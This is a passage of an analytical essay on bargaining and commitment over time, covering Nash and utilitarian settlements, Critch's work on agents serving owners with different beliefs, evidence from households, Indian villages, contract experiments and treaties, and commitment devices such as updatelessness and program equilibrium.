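Settling early under the Nash solution does no harm in this example, but in others it makes one party worse off. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the parties bargain over a job worth 4 to Alice, which makes no difference to Bob, or an hour worth 1 to each of them. If they wait for the toss, Alice gets either the job or half the hour, which averages 2.25, and Bob averages 0.25. If they bargain before the toss, the product of their gains is largest when Bob gets the whole hour, because Alice already expects 2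 from the chance of the job. Bob then expects 0.5. Both results are efficient, but Alice has a reason to delay the talks and Bob has a reason to hurry them.

A party may also try to gain by making an early demand on its own, though this insures nobody, unlike an early agreement. In the model in *Preemption or Wait and See?*, each of two parties can commit to a demand before they know how much there is to share, or wait until they know. If early demands add up to more than the total, talks break down. Even so, when there is little uncertainty about the total, committing early is each party's best choice, whatever the other does.

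The weighted sum avoids these conflicts over timing only if the parties have already agreed on the weights. For two parties, *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) adds that the rule needs an egalitarian way to break ties. One proposal for setting the weights, the relative utilitarian rule, counts each party's gain as a fraction of the most it could have gained. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (2018) presents this rule as efficient beforehand when the parties face a lottery over future bargaining problems, unlike the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. But the parties have to set the scale once for the whole lottery. If Alice and Bob rescaled their utilities after learning the yield, Bob would get 2.5 hours out of ten or 10 out of forty, and both would prefer something steadier. If they set the scale beforehand, he gets 6.94 hours in either case.

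Waiting and then applying the Nash solution is wasteful in most problems of this kind, including those where each party starts with private information. The working paper *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2019) describes a laptop manufacturer and a chip supplier who must divide their future profit. The supplier knows whether its chip will be old or new, and the manufacturer knows whether its other components will be old or new. Each thinks the other is equally likely to have the old or the new version, and both will know which versions they have when production starts. The manufacturer cares only about its expected profit, and the supplier's utility is the square root of its profit, so the Nash solution always gives the supplier a third of the total profit.

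| Chip | Other components | Total profit | Supplier's share under the Nash solution, applied later | Share that depends only on the chip | Flat share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | $12 million | $4 million | $3.5 million | $4 million |
| Old | New | $9 million | $3 million | $3.5 million | $4 million |
| New | Old | $12 million | $4 million | $4.5 million | $4 million |
| New | New | $15 million | $5 million | $4.5 million | $4 million |

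If the parties wait, a supplier with the old chip expects $3.5 million on average, but it could get $0.5 million more or less depending on the manufacturer's components, which it doesn't know. The manufacturer doesn't mind risk, so it could guarantee the supplier $3.5 million at no expected cost. It could also guarantee $4.5 million to a supplier with the new chip. The flat $4 million is efficient too, but a supplier with the new chip would do better by waiting.

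de Clippel and colleagues show that this inefficiency arises in almost all bargaining problems with smooth frontiers. It need not be large, however. The supplier with the old chip would pay only about $18,000 to be rid of its risk. They also model the bargaining itself, and find that as the risk of a breakdown becomes small, any efficient agreement the two sides reach in this example is the one in which the supplier's share depends only on its chip.

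### When the parties expect different things

The two powers agreed on the odds, and Forethought notes that none of its deals depends on disagreement about them. Parties who disagree can also gain by betting. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied how a machine should act for two owners with different beliefs and aims.

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between its two owners. Each owner gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. One is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and the other is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to the first owner when it sees red and to the second when it sees green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer this to half the cake. But a robot with fixed weights on their utilities would ignore the colour, since the colour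 doesn't affect how much either owner enjoys cake. Critch proves that any such robot leaves at least one owner with an expected utility below 27.

The efficient rule follows from the argument in the first section about weighted sums. A policy specifies what the merged agent will do after each possible observation. The parties can randomise between policies, so the pairs of expected utilities they can reach form a convex set. Every efficient policy therefore maximises

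*w*₁ × E₁(*U*₁) + *w*₂ × E₂(*U*₂)

for some weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. E₁ is an expectation under the first party's probabilities and E₂ is one under the second's, because each party judges a policy by its own beliefs. Each expectation is an average over the possible observations, so the whole sum splits into one term for each observation *o*:

*w*₁ × P₁(*o*) × E₁(*U*₁ given *o*) + *w*₂ × P₂(*o*) × E₂(*U*₂ given *o*)

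The merged agent's actions after seeing *o* affect only the term for *o*, so the best policy maximises each term separately. Once it has seen *o*, the agent acts as though each party's weight had been multiplied by the probability that party gave to *o*, making the weights *w*₁ × P₁(*o*) and *w*₂ × P₂(*o*). If the agent's actions influence what it sees, these are the probabilities given those actions. If the parties have the same beliefs, both weights are multiplied by the same number, which leaves their ratio unchanged and gives Harsanyi's fixed weights.

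Suppose Carol and Dan disagree about when the rains will come, which has no effect on their harvests. Carol gives early rain a probability of 0.6 each year and Dan gives it 0.3, and their manager starts with equal weights. If the rains come early three years running, she multiplies Carol's weight by 0.6³ = 0.216 and Dan's by 0.3³ = 0.027. The ratio is 8 to 1, so their weights are now 8/9 and 1/9. A late rain would have moved the weights towards Dan.

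Carol gets more grain because she was better at predicting rain. Critch explains that the manager is settling a bet that both parties wanted. If the manager did not shift the weights, Carol and Dan could both expect to gain from a further bet, so the manager's policy would not have been efficient when they chose it.

### When the loser wants to leave

With logarithmic utility, the manager divides the two tonnes of grain in proportion to the weights. After the three early rains, Carol gets 1.78 tonnes and Dan gets 0.22. Dan would harvest 0.5 tonnes on his own even in a bad season, so if the bet is over and the weights will no longer change, he does better by leaving at once, however patient he is.

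Dan may stay if the bet continues, because a party that still trusts its own forecasts expects to win back its weight. He becomes more likely to leave once he accepts that Carol was right about the rain.

Critch's theorem has no participation constraint. He acknowledges that an efficient policy can give a party less than it could get without an agreement, but he discusses this as a problem for the initial bargain. Dan, however, wants to leave after signing terms that looked good to him. To keep him, the manager would have to stop the shift at the point where he was just willing to stay. Carol would foresee this, so she and Dan could bet only as much as the loser would give up rather than leave.

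The rule also fails for unforeseen situations. If both parties gave an observation zero probability, both weights become zero and their ratio is undefined. Any action is then compatible with an efficient policy, since neither party thought the agent's choice in that case could matter. If only one party gave the observation zero probability, that party's weight falls to zero and stays there. Suppose Alice had given the software update a 1% chance and Bob had never considered it. A manager who recorded Bob's view as a probability of zero would permanently ignore his interests once the update arrived, although he had never knowingly bet against it.

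The parties could avoid zeros by setting aside a small probability for anything they have not thought of, but the later weights would then depend on arbitrary numbers. If Alice set aside one chance in a thousand and Bob one in ten thousand, the first surprise would multiply her weight relative to his by ten.

The theorem also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If Dan has rainfall records that Carol has never seen, she should ask for them before she bets. The manager has to learn these beliefs from the parties, and Critch warns that the parties may gain by misreporting them.

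### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Some theorists deny that a group should respect this kind of agreement. To prefer the bet on the cake's colour to half a cake, the first owner must think red is at least two-thirds likely, and the second must think it is at most one-third likely. They agree to the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the chance of red.

The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish between applying the Pareto principle to people's preferences before the uncertainty resolves and to their preferences afterwards. The cake bet satisfies the principle beforehand, but afterwards the owner who got nothing would rather have had half.

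*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) illustrates the problem with an example from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, in which two gentlemen are considering a duel. Each gives himself an 85% chance of winning, and both value winning at 1. Losing is worth −5 to the first and 0 to the second, who doesn't mind dying. Not fighting is worth 0 to both. The duel is therefore worth 0.10 to the first and 0.85 to the second, so both want to fight. A merged agent that averaged their utilities and beliefs would value the duel at −0.75 and refuse.

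One proposed remedy is to respect a unanimous preference only if the parties could still have it while sharing the same beliefs. This rules out the cake bet but not the duel, because both men would still want to fight if they agreed that the first had, say, a 90% chance of winning. The second man doesn't believe that, and neither would someone who averaged their views, so the remedy looks too weak.

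Dietrich adds that people can agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. Suppose everyone in Britain believes that leaving the European Union will harm the economy. Half believe it because they think government advisers predicted harm and are reliable. The others think the advisers predicted no harm and are usually wrong. Their shared conclusion gives little support to either side's reasons. Dietrich therefore requires the group to follow a unanimous preference only when its members share all their beliefs.

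He also requires that the group's preferences change continuously with its members' preferences, and that when everyone learns something, the group revises its preferences as a single Bayesian would. He proves that a group meets all these requirements only if it takes a weighted sum of its members' utilities and pools their probabilities geometrically, by raising each probability to a power and multiplying the results. With two equally weighted members, the group takes the square root of the product of their probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1.

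An ordinary average of beliefs fails the requirement about learning. The second gentleman is confident partly because he sees a 70% chance that he has the better weapon, while his opponent sees only a 10% chance. Suppose both learn that he does not. If the group averages their original beliefs and then updates the average, it gets an 83% chance that the first man will win, and it should want the duel. If each man updates his own beliefs before the group averages them, it gets 72%, and it should refuse. Geometric pooling gives 80% in either order.

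Under Dietrich's rule with equal weights, Carol and Dan's manager would give early rain a probability of about 44.5% and keep dividing the grain equally, whatever the rains did. She would refuse a bet that both of them wanted when they hired her. Refusing makes sense for an official who has to look after both farmers, but it is harder to require of people who are free to bet with each other anyway. A merged agent also has a practical reason to keep such bets small if its members can leave, because the loser may do so.

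The two powers may also fail to reach an early deal because they disagree about who is likely to win. If each gives itself a 95% chance of winning, each will demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, so no division will satisfy both. Both would then prefer racing to an even split, although at least one would prefer the even split under any odds they agreed on. If comparing their evidence led them to agree on the odds, some division would again suit both, unless one was almost certain to win.

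## What do households, villages, laboratories and treaties show?

A married couple is an example of a merged agent. The spouses have different tastes, but they pool their money, decide together how much each will work, and support each other through bad years. Neither can make a binding promise never to leave. Economists can estimate the couple's utility weights, which they call Pareto weights, from each spouse's spending or hours of work, and then check whether the weights change when one spouse gets unexpected news.

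### What a raise should do to a marriage

*Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply* (Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues, 2023) explains how three kinds of commitment between spouses predict different responses to news. Under full commitment, the spouses agree on a plan when they marry and keep to it whatever happens. Under no commitment, they bargain again in every period. Under limited commitment, the weights change only when one spouse would otherwise leave, as they did for Carol and Dan, the two farmers who insured each other.

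Suppose a husband and wife both have logarithmic utility and start with equal weights, so each gets half of what the household spends. The wife then gets an unexpected temporary raise. The table shows how her share might change. The 55% and 53% are made up, but the pattern follows from the theory.

| Kind of commitment | Wife's share before the raise | During the raise | After it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
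| Full | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| None | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Limited, small raise | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Limited, large raise | 50% | 53% | 53% |

Theloudis and colleagues point out that keeping to the old share after a small raise takes a good deal of commitment, because a new bargain would favour the wife.

The same reasoning applies to a government that pays wives a temporary benefit to strengthen their position at home. Under full commitment, the payment would not change how couples divide their resources. Under no commitment, it would help wives only while it lasted. Under limited commitment, the gain could outlast the payment.

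Surveys rarely record which spouse consumes what, but they often record hours of work. A spouse with more weight in the household's decisions can take part of the gain as leisure, so if a raise strengthens the wife's position, that shift should lead her to work less and her husband to work more. But the raise also encourages her to work more because each hour pays more, so her own hours at the time of the raise are a poor guide to her weight. Her husband's hours are more informative, provided that researchers account for the household's income and wealth.

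### Surprises since the wedding

Mazzocco (2007), in *Household Intertemporal Behaviour*, designed the first test of full commitment between spouses. He built one model in which couples keep to an efficient plan and another in which they can't commit to one. Each model yields equations for how a household spreads its spending over time, and the full-commitment equations are a special case of the others. He used data on American households' consumption to test whether the special case was enough to explain what couples did, and he rejected full commitment.

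Even under full commitment, a wife who earns more than her husband may get a larger share, because the couple could have expected her to earn more and bargained accordingly before the wedding. But with such commitment, her share should not rise if she later earns more than they expected. Lise and Yamada (2019), in *Household Sharing and Commitment*, separated the effects of expected and unexpected earnings with a Japanese survey that began in 1993. The survey records what each spouse spends on themselves and how much time each gives to leisure, paid work and housework.

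Differences in the wages that spouses could expect when they married strongly affected how couples divided spending and time. Unexpected wage changes after marriage also mattered, but only if they were large. In an earlier version of the paper, Lise and Yamada (2014) estimated that an unpredicted change in relative wages had about half the effect of an equal difference between couples. In the published version, the bargaining weights responded about twice as strongly in the year before a divorce.

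This resembles the last two rows of the table, where a small raise has no effect and a large one changes the weights. It fits limited commitment better than no commitment, under which even small surprises should matter. But the 2014 estimate for small changes was not statistically significant, so the effect could be zero or merely too small to detect. The stronger response before a divorce also fits limited commitment, since those couples were presumably close to the point where someone would leave. But it might equally reflect cooperation that had already begun to break down.

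Other researchers have rejected full commitment by studying inheritances in the United States and pensions in Japan. Theloudis and colleagues observe that if current news changes the weights, the couple is not fully committed, but no test based on current news can show whether the spouses have limited commitment or none.

### Does old news still matter?

Theloudis and colleagues added past news to the test so that it could distinguish limited commitment from no commitment. Under no commitment, a raise from some years ago should affect today's bargain only through the couple's current wages and savings. Under limited commitment, the raise may also have changed the bargaining weights, which are the starting point for later decisions.

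They used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which interviewed the same American households every two years from 1999 to 2019. Their sample had 13,955 observations of married couples aged 21 to 65 in which both spouses worked. They treated the part of a wage change that characteristics such as age and education didn't predict as a surprise. They then estimated how each spouse's hours responded, holding constant the household's income, wealth and consumption and the partner's earnings.

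| Surprise | Full commitment predicts | No commitment predicts | Limited commitment predicts | Husbands' hours | Wives' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's current raise | No effect | Up | Up | Up | No clear effect |
| Own raise, one survey earlier | No effect | No effect | Down | Down | Down |
| Partner's raise, one survey earlier | No effect | No effect | Up | Up | No clear effect |

The results for husbands match limited commitment in every row. Wives also worked less after their own earlier raises, but the other two estimates for them were too imprecise to show an effect. In the simplest version of the test, Theloudis and colleagues rejected both full commitment and no commitment. If either were true, results this far from its prediction would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time. The evidence against no commitment was weaker in a version that let the effects vary with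 each couple's hours and earnings. If there were no commitment, chance would produce results like these about 2.5% of the time for men and 3.2% for women.

Errors in reported wages and hours are unlikely to explain the rejection of full commitment, because they generally push the estimates towards zero, which is what full commitment predicts. However, the sample loses couples who divorced between surveys and couples in which one spouse stopped working, and bargaining may have mattered most in those couples.

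The evidence that the weights depend on past events is also less direct than the test results suggest. The test looks at changes in hours. In the table of the wife's raise, her share moves once and then stays there, so her hours should not fall again two years later. Theloudis and colleagues predict a further fall because they approximate the stepwise changes in the weight with a smooth process, in which the effect of a raise builds up over time. Couples who bargained from scratch every year but took time to change their jobs or hours might show a similar delay.

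Past bargaining weights also have little estimated influence on current ones. In one version of the model, a weight that was 10% higher in the previous survey is associated with a weight only about 0.15% higher in the current one. For Carol and Dan, the old weights would carry over in full unless one of them was tempted to leave. The effect on behaviour is also small, as a 10% change in an earlier wage changes hours by 0.1% to 0.5% on average.

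When Theloudis and colleagues split their sample by type of couple, spouses with the same level of education came closer to full commitment than spouses with different levels. So did older couples still in their first marriage. When a wife earned at least as much as her husband, her working hours seemed to respond more to bargaining and his less, though this difference was not statistically significant. Most estimates of how the effects vary between couples were too imprecise to support firm conclusions.

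### Fifteen European countries

The American study could rule out full commitment and no commitment, since any effect of past news would count against both, but it had no formal way to rule out limited commitment. For example, if a wife's raise led her to work more two years later, the study would reject the first two models. That result would also contradict limited commitment, which predicts that the raise would give her more bargaining weight and therefore more leisure.

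*Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply* (Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether the effects had the right signs, using annual surveys of 39,804 working couples in 15 European countries between 2005 and 2019. The table gives p-values for five countries. A p-value is the probability of getting results at least as far from a hypothesis's predictions as those observed if the hypothesis is true, so a low value is evidence against the hypothesis.

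| Country | Full commitment | No commitment, with sign test | Limited commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.686 |
| Greece | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.087 |
| Hungary | 0.061 | 0.110 | 0.989 |
| Spain | 0.066 | 0.053 | 0.418 |
| United Kingdom | 0.498 | 0.492 | 0.486 |

Chiappori and colleagues conclude that they can reject full commitment and no commitment in all but four of the 15 countries (Bulgaria, Cyprus, Slovakia and the United Kingdom). That count uses a 10% threshold and the older test of no commitment, which ignores signs. With the newer test and a 5% threshold, they could reject no commitment in eight countries. They could not reject limited commitment in any country at the 5% level, and could reject it only in Greece at the 10% level.

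Passing this test is not always strong evidence for limited commitment. The British survey showed no clear effect of wage surprises, so its results are compatible with all three kinds of commitment. Limited commitment fails only if the estimates clearly have the wrong sign, and estimates close to zero seldom do. The Austrian result is more informative because husbands and wives both worked less after their own earlier raises, and the other two hypotheses failed badly.

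In most countries where the estimates had the expected signs for both spouses, a 10% wage change in the previous year shifted working hours by up to 1% through its effect on bargaining weights alone. In Italy and Luxembourg, the shift was up to 3%. In Bulgaria and Cyprus, the estimates implied that a raise weakened a wife's bargaining position, which no bargaining theory predicts, but neither country's data were precise enough to reject any of the hypotheses.

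Chiappori and colleagues also repeated the test with news from one year further back, which left 26,032 of their original 65,716 usable observations. The results still favoured limited commitment in seven countries, but in Cyprus they now rejected all three hypotheses. When they looked only at legally married couples, or only at couples with children, they found slightly less evidence against full commitment, as one would expect if marriage and children make leaving harder.

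### Risk sharing in Indian villages

Villagers face a problem similar to that of couples, but with more partners and no marriage contract. Robert Townsend's *Risk and Insurance in Village India* (1994) used surveys of three poor farming villages in southern India to test for full insurance. Under full insurance, villagers share all their risks, so a household's consumption should rise and fall with the village's total and not depend on its own harvest. With no insurance, each household would live off its own income and savings. Townsend rejected full insurance statistically but found it a surprisingly good approximation, because a household's own income had little effect on its consumption after he accounted for the village average.

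Ligon, Thomas and Worrall tested whether limited commitment could explain the remaining effect of income on consumption. They used their model of moving weights to predict how consumption would respond to income in three Indian villages, and compared the predictions with households' actual consumption. The model explained how consumption responded to income over time, and did so better than either full insurance or no insurance.

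The model did much worse at explaining why some households consumed more than others. This matters for a merged agent because the model appears to describe how shares change better than how large they are. Part of the difficulty may be that a household's weight depends on all its options outside the arrangement, including help from relatives elsewhere, which a survey of harvests and spending won't fully capture.

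Incomplete insurance also has other possible causes. A farmer might hide part of a good harvest to avoid sharing it, or work less hard because his neighbours will make up a shortfall. Cynthia Kinnan's *Distinguishing Barriers to Insurance in Thai Villages* (2022) compares these explanations with limited commitment by examining how past consumption predicts current consumption. Hidden income could fully explain the pattern in rural Thailand, but limited commitment and low effort could not. Villagers who cannot see each other's harvests would have trouble sharing them even if a court enforced every promise. Incomplete insurance therefore isn't enough to show that people are tempted to leave.

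### Rigid and flexible contracts in the laboratory

An experimenter can control what people know and which promises are enforceable. Ernst Fehr, Oliver Hart and Christian Zehnder did this in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2011), where participants played buyers and sellers. The title comes from Hart and John Moore's theory that a contract affects what each side feels entitled to. If a contract permits several outcomes, each party may feel entitled to one of the better ones and resent getting less.

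In the experiment, a buyer chose between two kinds of contract before anyone knew the seller's costs. A rigid contract fixed the price. A flexible contract set a range, from which the buyer would later pick a price. Sellers competed for the contract in an auction. Their costs then had an 80% chance of being low and a 20% chance of being high. The fixed price could not cover high costs, so no trade took place under a rigid contract when costs were high. A flexible contract allowed trade whether costs were low or high.

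Once the price was settled, the seller could deliver normal or lower quality. Choosing lower quality cost the seller a little and harmed the buyer much more. A seller who cared only about money would never choose it, so standard theory predicts that buyers will prefer the flexible contract and gain from the extra trades.

Buyers chose rigid and flexible contracts about equally often. Sellers lowered quality in about 6% of trades under rigid contracts. Under flexible contracts, they did so in about 25% of trades when costs were low and 30% when costs were high, even though buyers tended to pay more than the minimum. Flexibility therefore allowed trades that a fixed price would have ruled out, but it also led to more retaliation in trades that would have happened anyway.

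The competition between sellers seems to matter. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder argue that it made the fixed price look legitimate, because sellers had bid for it and no individual buyer had imposed it. A rigid price that one party dictated might cause as much resentment as a flexible one. In a later experiment, *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (2015), they let the parties make informal promises and renegotiate. The basic pattern held, but having these options changed how people judged the outcome even when nobody used them.

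The experiment gives a reason to avoid leaving terms to one party's discretion, but not to avoid every contract whose terms vary with events. If Bob had received a third of whatever the machine yielded, as he and Alice considered, his hours would have varied, but neither of them would have had a later choice that the other could resent. A clause that let Alice pick any share for Bob between a fifth and a half would be closer to the flexible contract. If she picked a quarter, he might feel cheated, even though he had agreed to the range.

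### How treaties allow for change

States often have no court that can compel them to keep their agreements, and their treaties may last for decades. *The Continent of International Law* (2016), by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, examines how states write treaties with this in mind. It uses a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations Treaty Series. Koremenos recorded whether each had a fixed duration, escape clauses that let a state temporarily suspend its obligations, and other such provisions.

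She found that states unsure how an agreement will turn out are more likely to limit its duration or include an escape clause. Her earlier article *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) applied the same approach to duration and renegotiation, and linked time limits to uncertainty about how the gains would be divided. A state that might end up with a bad share has reason to insist on a date for reviewing the terms.

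The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is one of her examples. In the 1960s, some countries without nuclear weapons feared that permanently renouncing such weapons would put them at a disadvantage in civilian nuclear technology. The treaty came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. By 1995 they had seen how it worked in practice, and they made it permanent. The treaty also lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal under that clause in 2003.

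Treaty law also has a rule for changes that the parties did not foresee. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state may invoke such a change to end a treaty only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Hungary relied on this rule to abandon a 1977 agreement with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. It cited political upheaval, the project's poor economic prospects and new knowledge about environmental damage. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected the argument. The court held that the new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and noted that the treaty's articles allowed the parties to adapt the project.

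Koremenos's evidence is about what states write down, which may differ from what they do later. A treaty without an escape clause may survive a crisis because its members quietly tolerate a breach. Nobody measured how uncertain the parties were when they signed, so the researchers have to judge it from the subject and history of each agreement.

### Lack of foresight or lack of enforcement?

The Indian evidence comes closest to isolating a lack of enforcement. Farmers in dry regions know that the rains sometimes fail, so if they still don't share the risk fully, a lack of foresight is probably not the reason. But Kinnan's result means that hidden income might be, so we can't be sure that the cause is a lack of enforcement.

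The household studies don't separate problems of foresight from problems of enforcement as clearly as their models do. In the models, spouses know every wage they might earn and agree on the probabilities, so only a temptation to leave can upset a plan made at marriage. Actual couples may never have considered some of the changes that researchers count as surprises. Lise and Yamada's finding that only large surprises matter therefore has two possible explanations. A large raise is more likely to make leaving attractive, and it is also more likely to be something the couple had no plan for. The lasting effects of past surprises don't show which explanation is right, because spouses who renegotiate after an unforeseen event may keep to the new terms.

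Treaties also make it hard to separate the effects of limited foresight from those of weak enforcement. States may limit a treaty's duration because they expect surprises, or because they know they will be tempted to break a permanent promise. The link Koremenos found between limited duration and uncertainty favours the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

In the laboratory, buyers and sellers knew both possible costs and their probabilities, so poor foresight can't explain why sellers retaliated. The experimenters enforced the agreed price terms, and sellers could retaliate only because the contract could not guarantee quality. But that lack of enforcement doesn't explain why they would pay to punish a buyer.

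None of these studies isolates the effect of a lack of foresight. An experiment that did so would have to let people make an agreement, confront them with something they had not considered, and still enforce the original terms. A comparison group would need to know about the possibility from the start. Schipper's lottery experiment introduced roughly this kind of surprise, but it tested attitudes to risk rather than agreements.

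## What could hold the parties to a deal without an outside enforcer?

Carol and Dan, the farmers who insure each other, share their grain because each expects to need the other again. That reason disappears when two parties will deal only once, or when one of them will soon be strong enough to do without the other. Such parties might still keep a deal if they are firmly disposed to honour agreements, even when they would gain by breaking them. They might also trust a deal if they can inspect, or help to build, whatever will carry it out.

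### A disposition to keep agreements

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it is in a person's own interest to have such a disposition. Suppose two firms each hold a spare part that the other needs. Sending a part costs $1,000, and receiving one is worth $3,000. If both send, each gains $2,000. But each saves $1,000 by not sending, whatever the other does, so if both always choose the most profitable act, neither will send. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

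In Gauthier's terms, a straightforward maximiser always picks the act with the best results for itself. A constrained maximiser does its part in a mutually beneficial agreement as long as it expects the other side to do the same. The constrained maximiser can gain from this restraint because others will make deals with it that they would refuse a straightforward maximiser.

How much a constrained maximiser gains depends on how well agents can judge each other, which Gauthier thought people do imperfectly but better than by guessing. Suppose half of all firms are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and trade with probability *p*. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, it mistakes the other for its own kind and sends a part for nothing with probability *q*. Before knowing whom it will meet, a constrained maximiser expects to gain 1,000*p*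 − 500*q* dollars, and a straightforward maximiser expects 1,500*q*. The constrained maximiser therefore expects more only if *p* is more than twice *q*. If only one firm in ten were a constrained maximiser, *p* would have to be more than six times *q*.

This argument shows at most that a firm should want the disposition. Once the other firm's part has arrived, the firm loses $1,000 and gains nothing by sending its own. Gauthier answered that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that was rational to adopt, but this seems to count too many acts as rational. Suppose a millionaire pays a man a fortune to take a pill that makes the man want to give away his coat whenever it rains. The man may be right to take the pill, but once he has the money he has no good reason to give away his coat.

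Gauthier also wanted people to keep to terms they would have reached in an imagined bargain. For two parties, these terms follow the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. People who never took part in that bargain can ask why it binds them, especially since a different imagined bargain would produce different terms.

Decision theorists who work on AI have developed a related idea called updatelessness. A policy is a complete plan for responding to whatever an agent might observe. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have been best to choose before it observed anything, even when another act now looks better. In the one-off deal that gives Bob 8 hours whatever the machine yields, Alice would like to reopen the deal if the yield is ten. An updateless Alice does not reopen it, because Bob would have refused to sign if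 he had expected her to.

But this reasoning assumes that Bob could predict what Alice would do. If he couldn't, her best policy would be to sign and then reopen the deal whenever the yield was ten, which would raise her average from 17 hours to 19.33. Like constrained maximisation, updatelessness therefore protects only a partner who can predict how the agent will behave.

### Promises made by a less informed self

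The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks of an agent as a coalition of parts that bargain with each other, much as a person's childhood goals may keep some influence over the adult. He acknowledges that nothing outside the agent enforces a bargain between its parts, and that later versions may face great pressure to break promises that go against their interests, especially ones based on mistakes. Alice kept her word because Bob could predict whether she would. An earlier self that knows much less usually can't predict whether a later one will comply, so the later self lacks Alice's reason to keep the promise.

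Ngo tentatively suggests that self-trust could hold the parties to a deal. An agent that breaks its past self's commitments has little reason to expect its future self to honour the ones it makes now. Every version of the agent could gain if they all honoured each other's commitments, so many agents might settle on doing so. Ngo leaves open whether such a convention exists.

The argument resembles the one for Carol and Dan, but Carol loses Dan's grain if she breaks their deal, whereas a future self has nothing to gain from punishing an old breach. Self-trust therefore gives the agent a reason to comply only if it sees its own choice as a good guide to what its later selves will choose. Self-trust also doesn't settle which promises to keep, because an agent that kept only the sensible ones could hope that its later selves would do the same for it.

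In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin offer a rule for promises that an agent made before it had thought of some relevant possibility. Their example is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. One driver can predict the other perfectly. If the predictable driver has a policy of always daring, the predictor swerves to avoid a crash, and the predictable driver loses nothing. She would lose 1 if she swerved while the predictor dared, and 10 if they crashed.

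Now suppose that some drivers are crazy and always dare. If the other driver is crazy with probability *c*, the predictable driver loses 10*c* on average by always daring. If her policy is instead to swerve whenever the other driver dares, she loses 1, because a normal predictor will foresee this and dare. She should therefore adopt the swerving policy if *c* is more than one in ten.

Now suppose she had never thought of crazy drivers when she committed to daring, and the possibility occurs to her only when she sees the other car dare. If she is closed-minded, she keeps to the old policy. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy drivers at the start, and which policy would have been best given that probability. She swerves if that probability is 20%, but dares if it is one in a million, even though the other car is coming straight at her. An agent that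 chose the best act from that moment on would swerve in both cases.

A normal predictor can exploit the driver's open-mindedness by daring on purpose, which makes her think of crazy drivers and swerve. She loses 1 where a closed-minded driver would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that in some situations no rule can both prevent this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that now looks best from the starting point. They would rather accept the exploitation. When a reader of *Open minded updatelessness* objected that revoking a commitment gives up value, they replied that the agent loses nothing in expectation under the probabilities it now thinks it should have started with.

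The reply is sound, but it makes those starting probabilities very important, and Macé and colleagues leave open how to set them. Alice and Bob had the same problem with the software update, where Bob's proper allowance depended on a probability neither had considered.

The philosopher Harry Lloyd suggested a different rule in a comment on Plant's essay about bargaining between moral theories. Suppose the delegate for a theory that a person barely believes trades for control over her choices in an event that looks very unlikely. If the event then happens, she seems bound to follow a theory she thinks is probably false, only because her earlier evidence was poor. Under Lloyd's rule, she should follow only the contracts that the delegates would have made earlier with the empirical evidence she has now.

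The two rules give Alice and Bob very different results. The table shows Bob's hours in two cases. In the first, they knew that ten and forty hours were equally likely and agreed on a steady 8.33 hours for Bob. In the second, they fixed their manager's weights before either had thought of the software update, and now think they should have given the update an even chance.

| Rule | Both yields foreseen, machine yields ten | Update unforeseen, machine yields forty |
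|---|---|---|
| Keep the original terms | 8.33 | 3.33 |
| Revise as if they had known every possibility from the start | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| Follow the contract they would have made on present evidence | 3.33 | 13.33 |

Lloyd's rule cancels Bob's insurance when he needs it, because Alice would not have sold it to him if she had known that the machine would yield only ten hours. This matters less for Lloyd's purpose, which is to keep a person who has learned better from being bound by old bets between moral theories. The rule would also leave Jenny's compromise intact, since her delegates traded because they cared about different issues, not because they were ignorant of anything. For separate people who want to share risks, the open-minded rule looks better because it repairs the omission without undoing the insurance, though they have to agree on a starting probability after they know who would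 benefit from a high one.

### Agents that can read each other

A disposition reassures the other party only if that party can detect it. If the parties act through computer programs, each side may be able to read the other's code. Suppose the two firms with spare parts use programs to decide whether to send them, and each program can read the other before it acts. Both firms choose a program that sends the part if the other program is identical to it and keeps the part otherwise. The two programs match, so both send the part and each firm gains $2,000.

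If one firm switches to a program that never sends, the two programs no longer match, so that firm receives nothing. Neither firm can do better by changing only its own program. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. The firms cooperate even if they never deal again. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between AI systems, thinks that powerful AIs might be able to make such conditional commitments.

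The simple version is fragile, since one stray character would make the programs differ and end the cooperation. Alice and Bob would also still have to bargain over which programs to use, because programs could enforce any division of the machine that both prefer to no deal. Each of them would also need to know that the code they had read was the code that would run.

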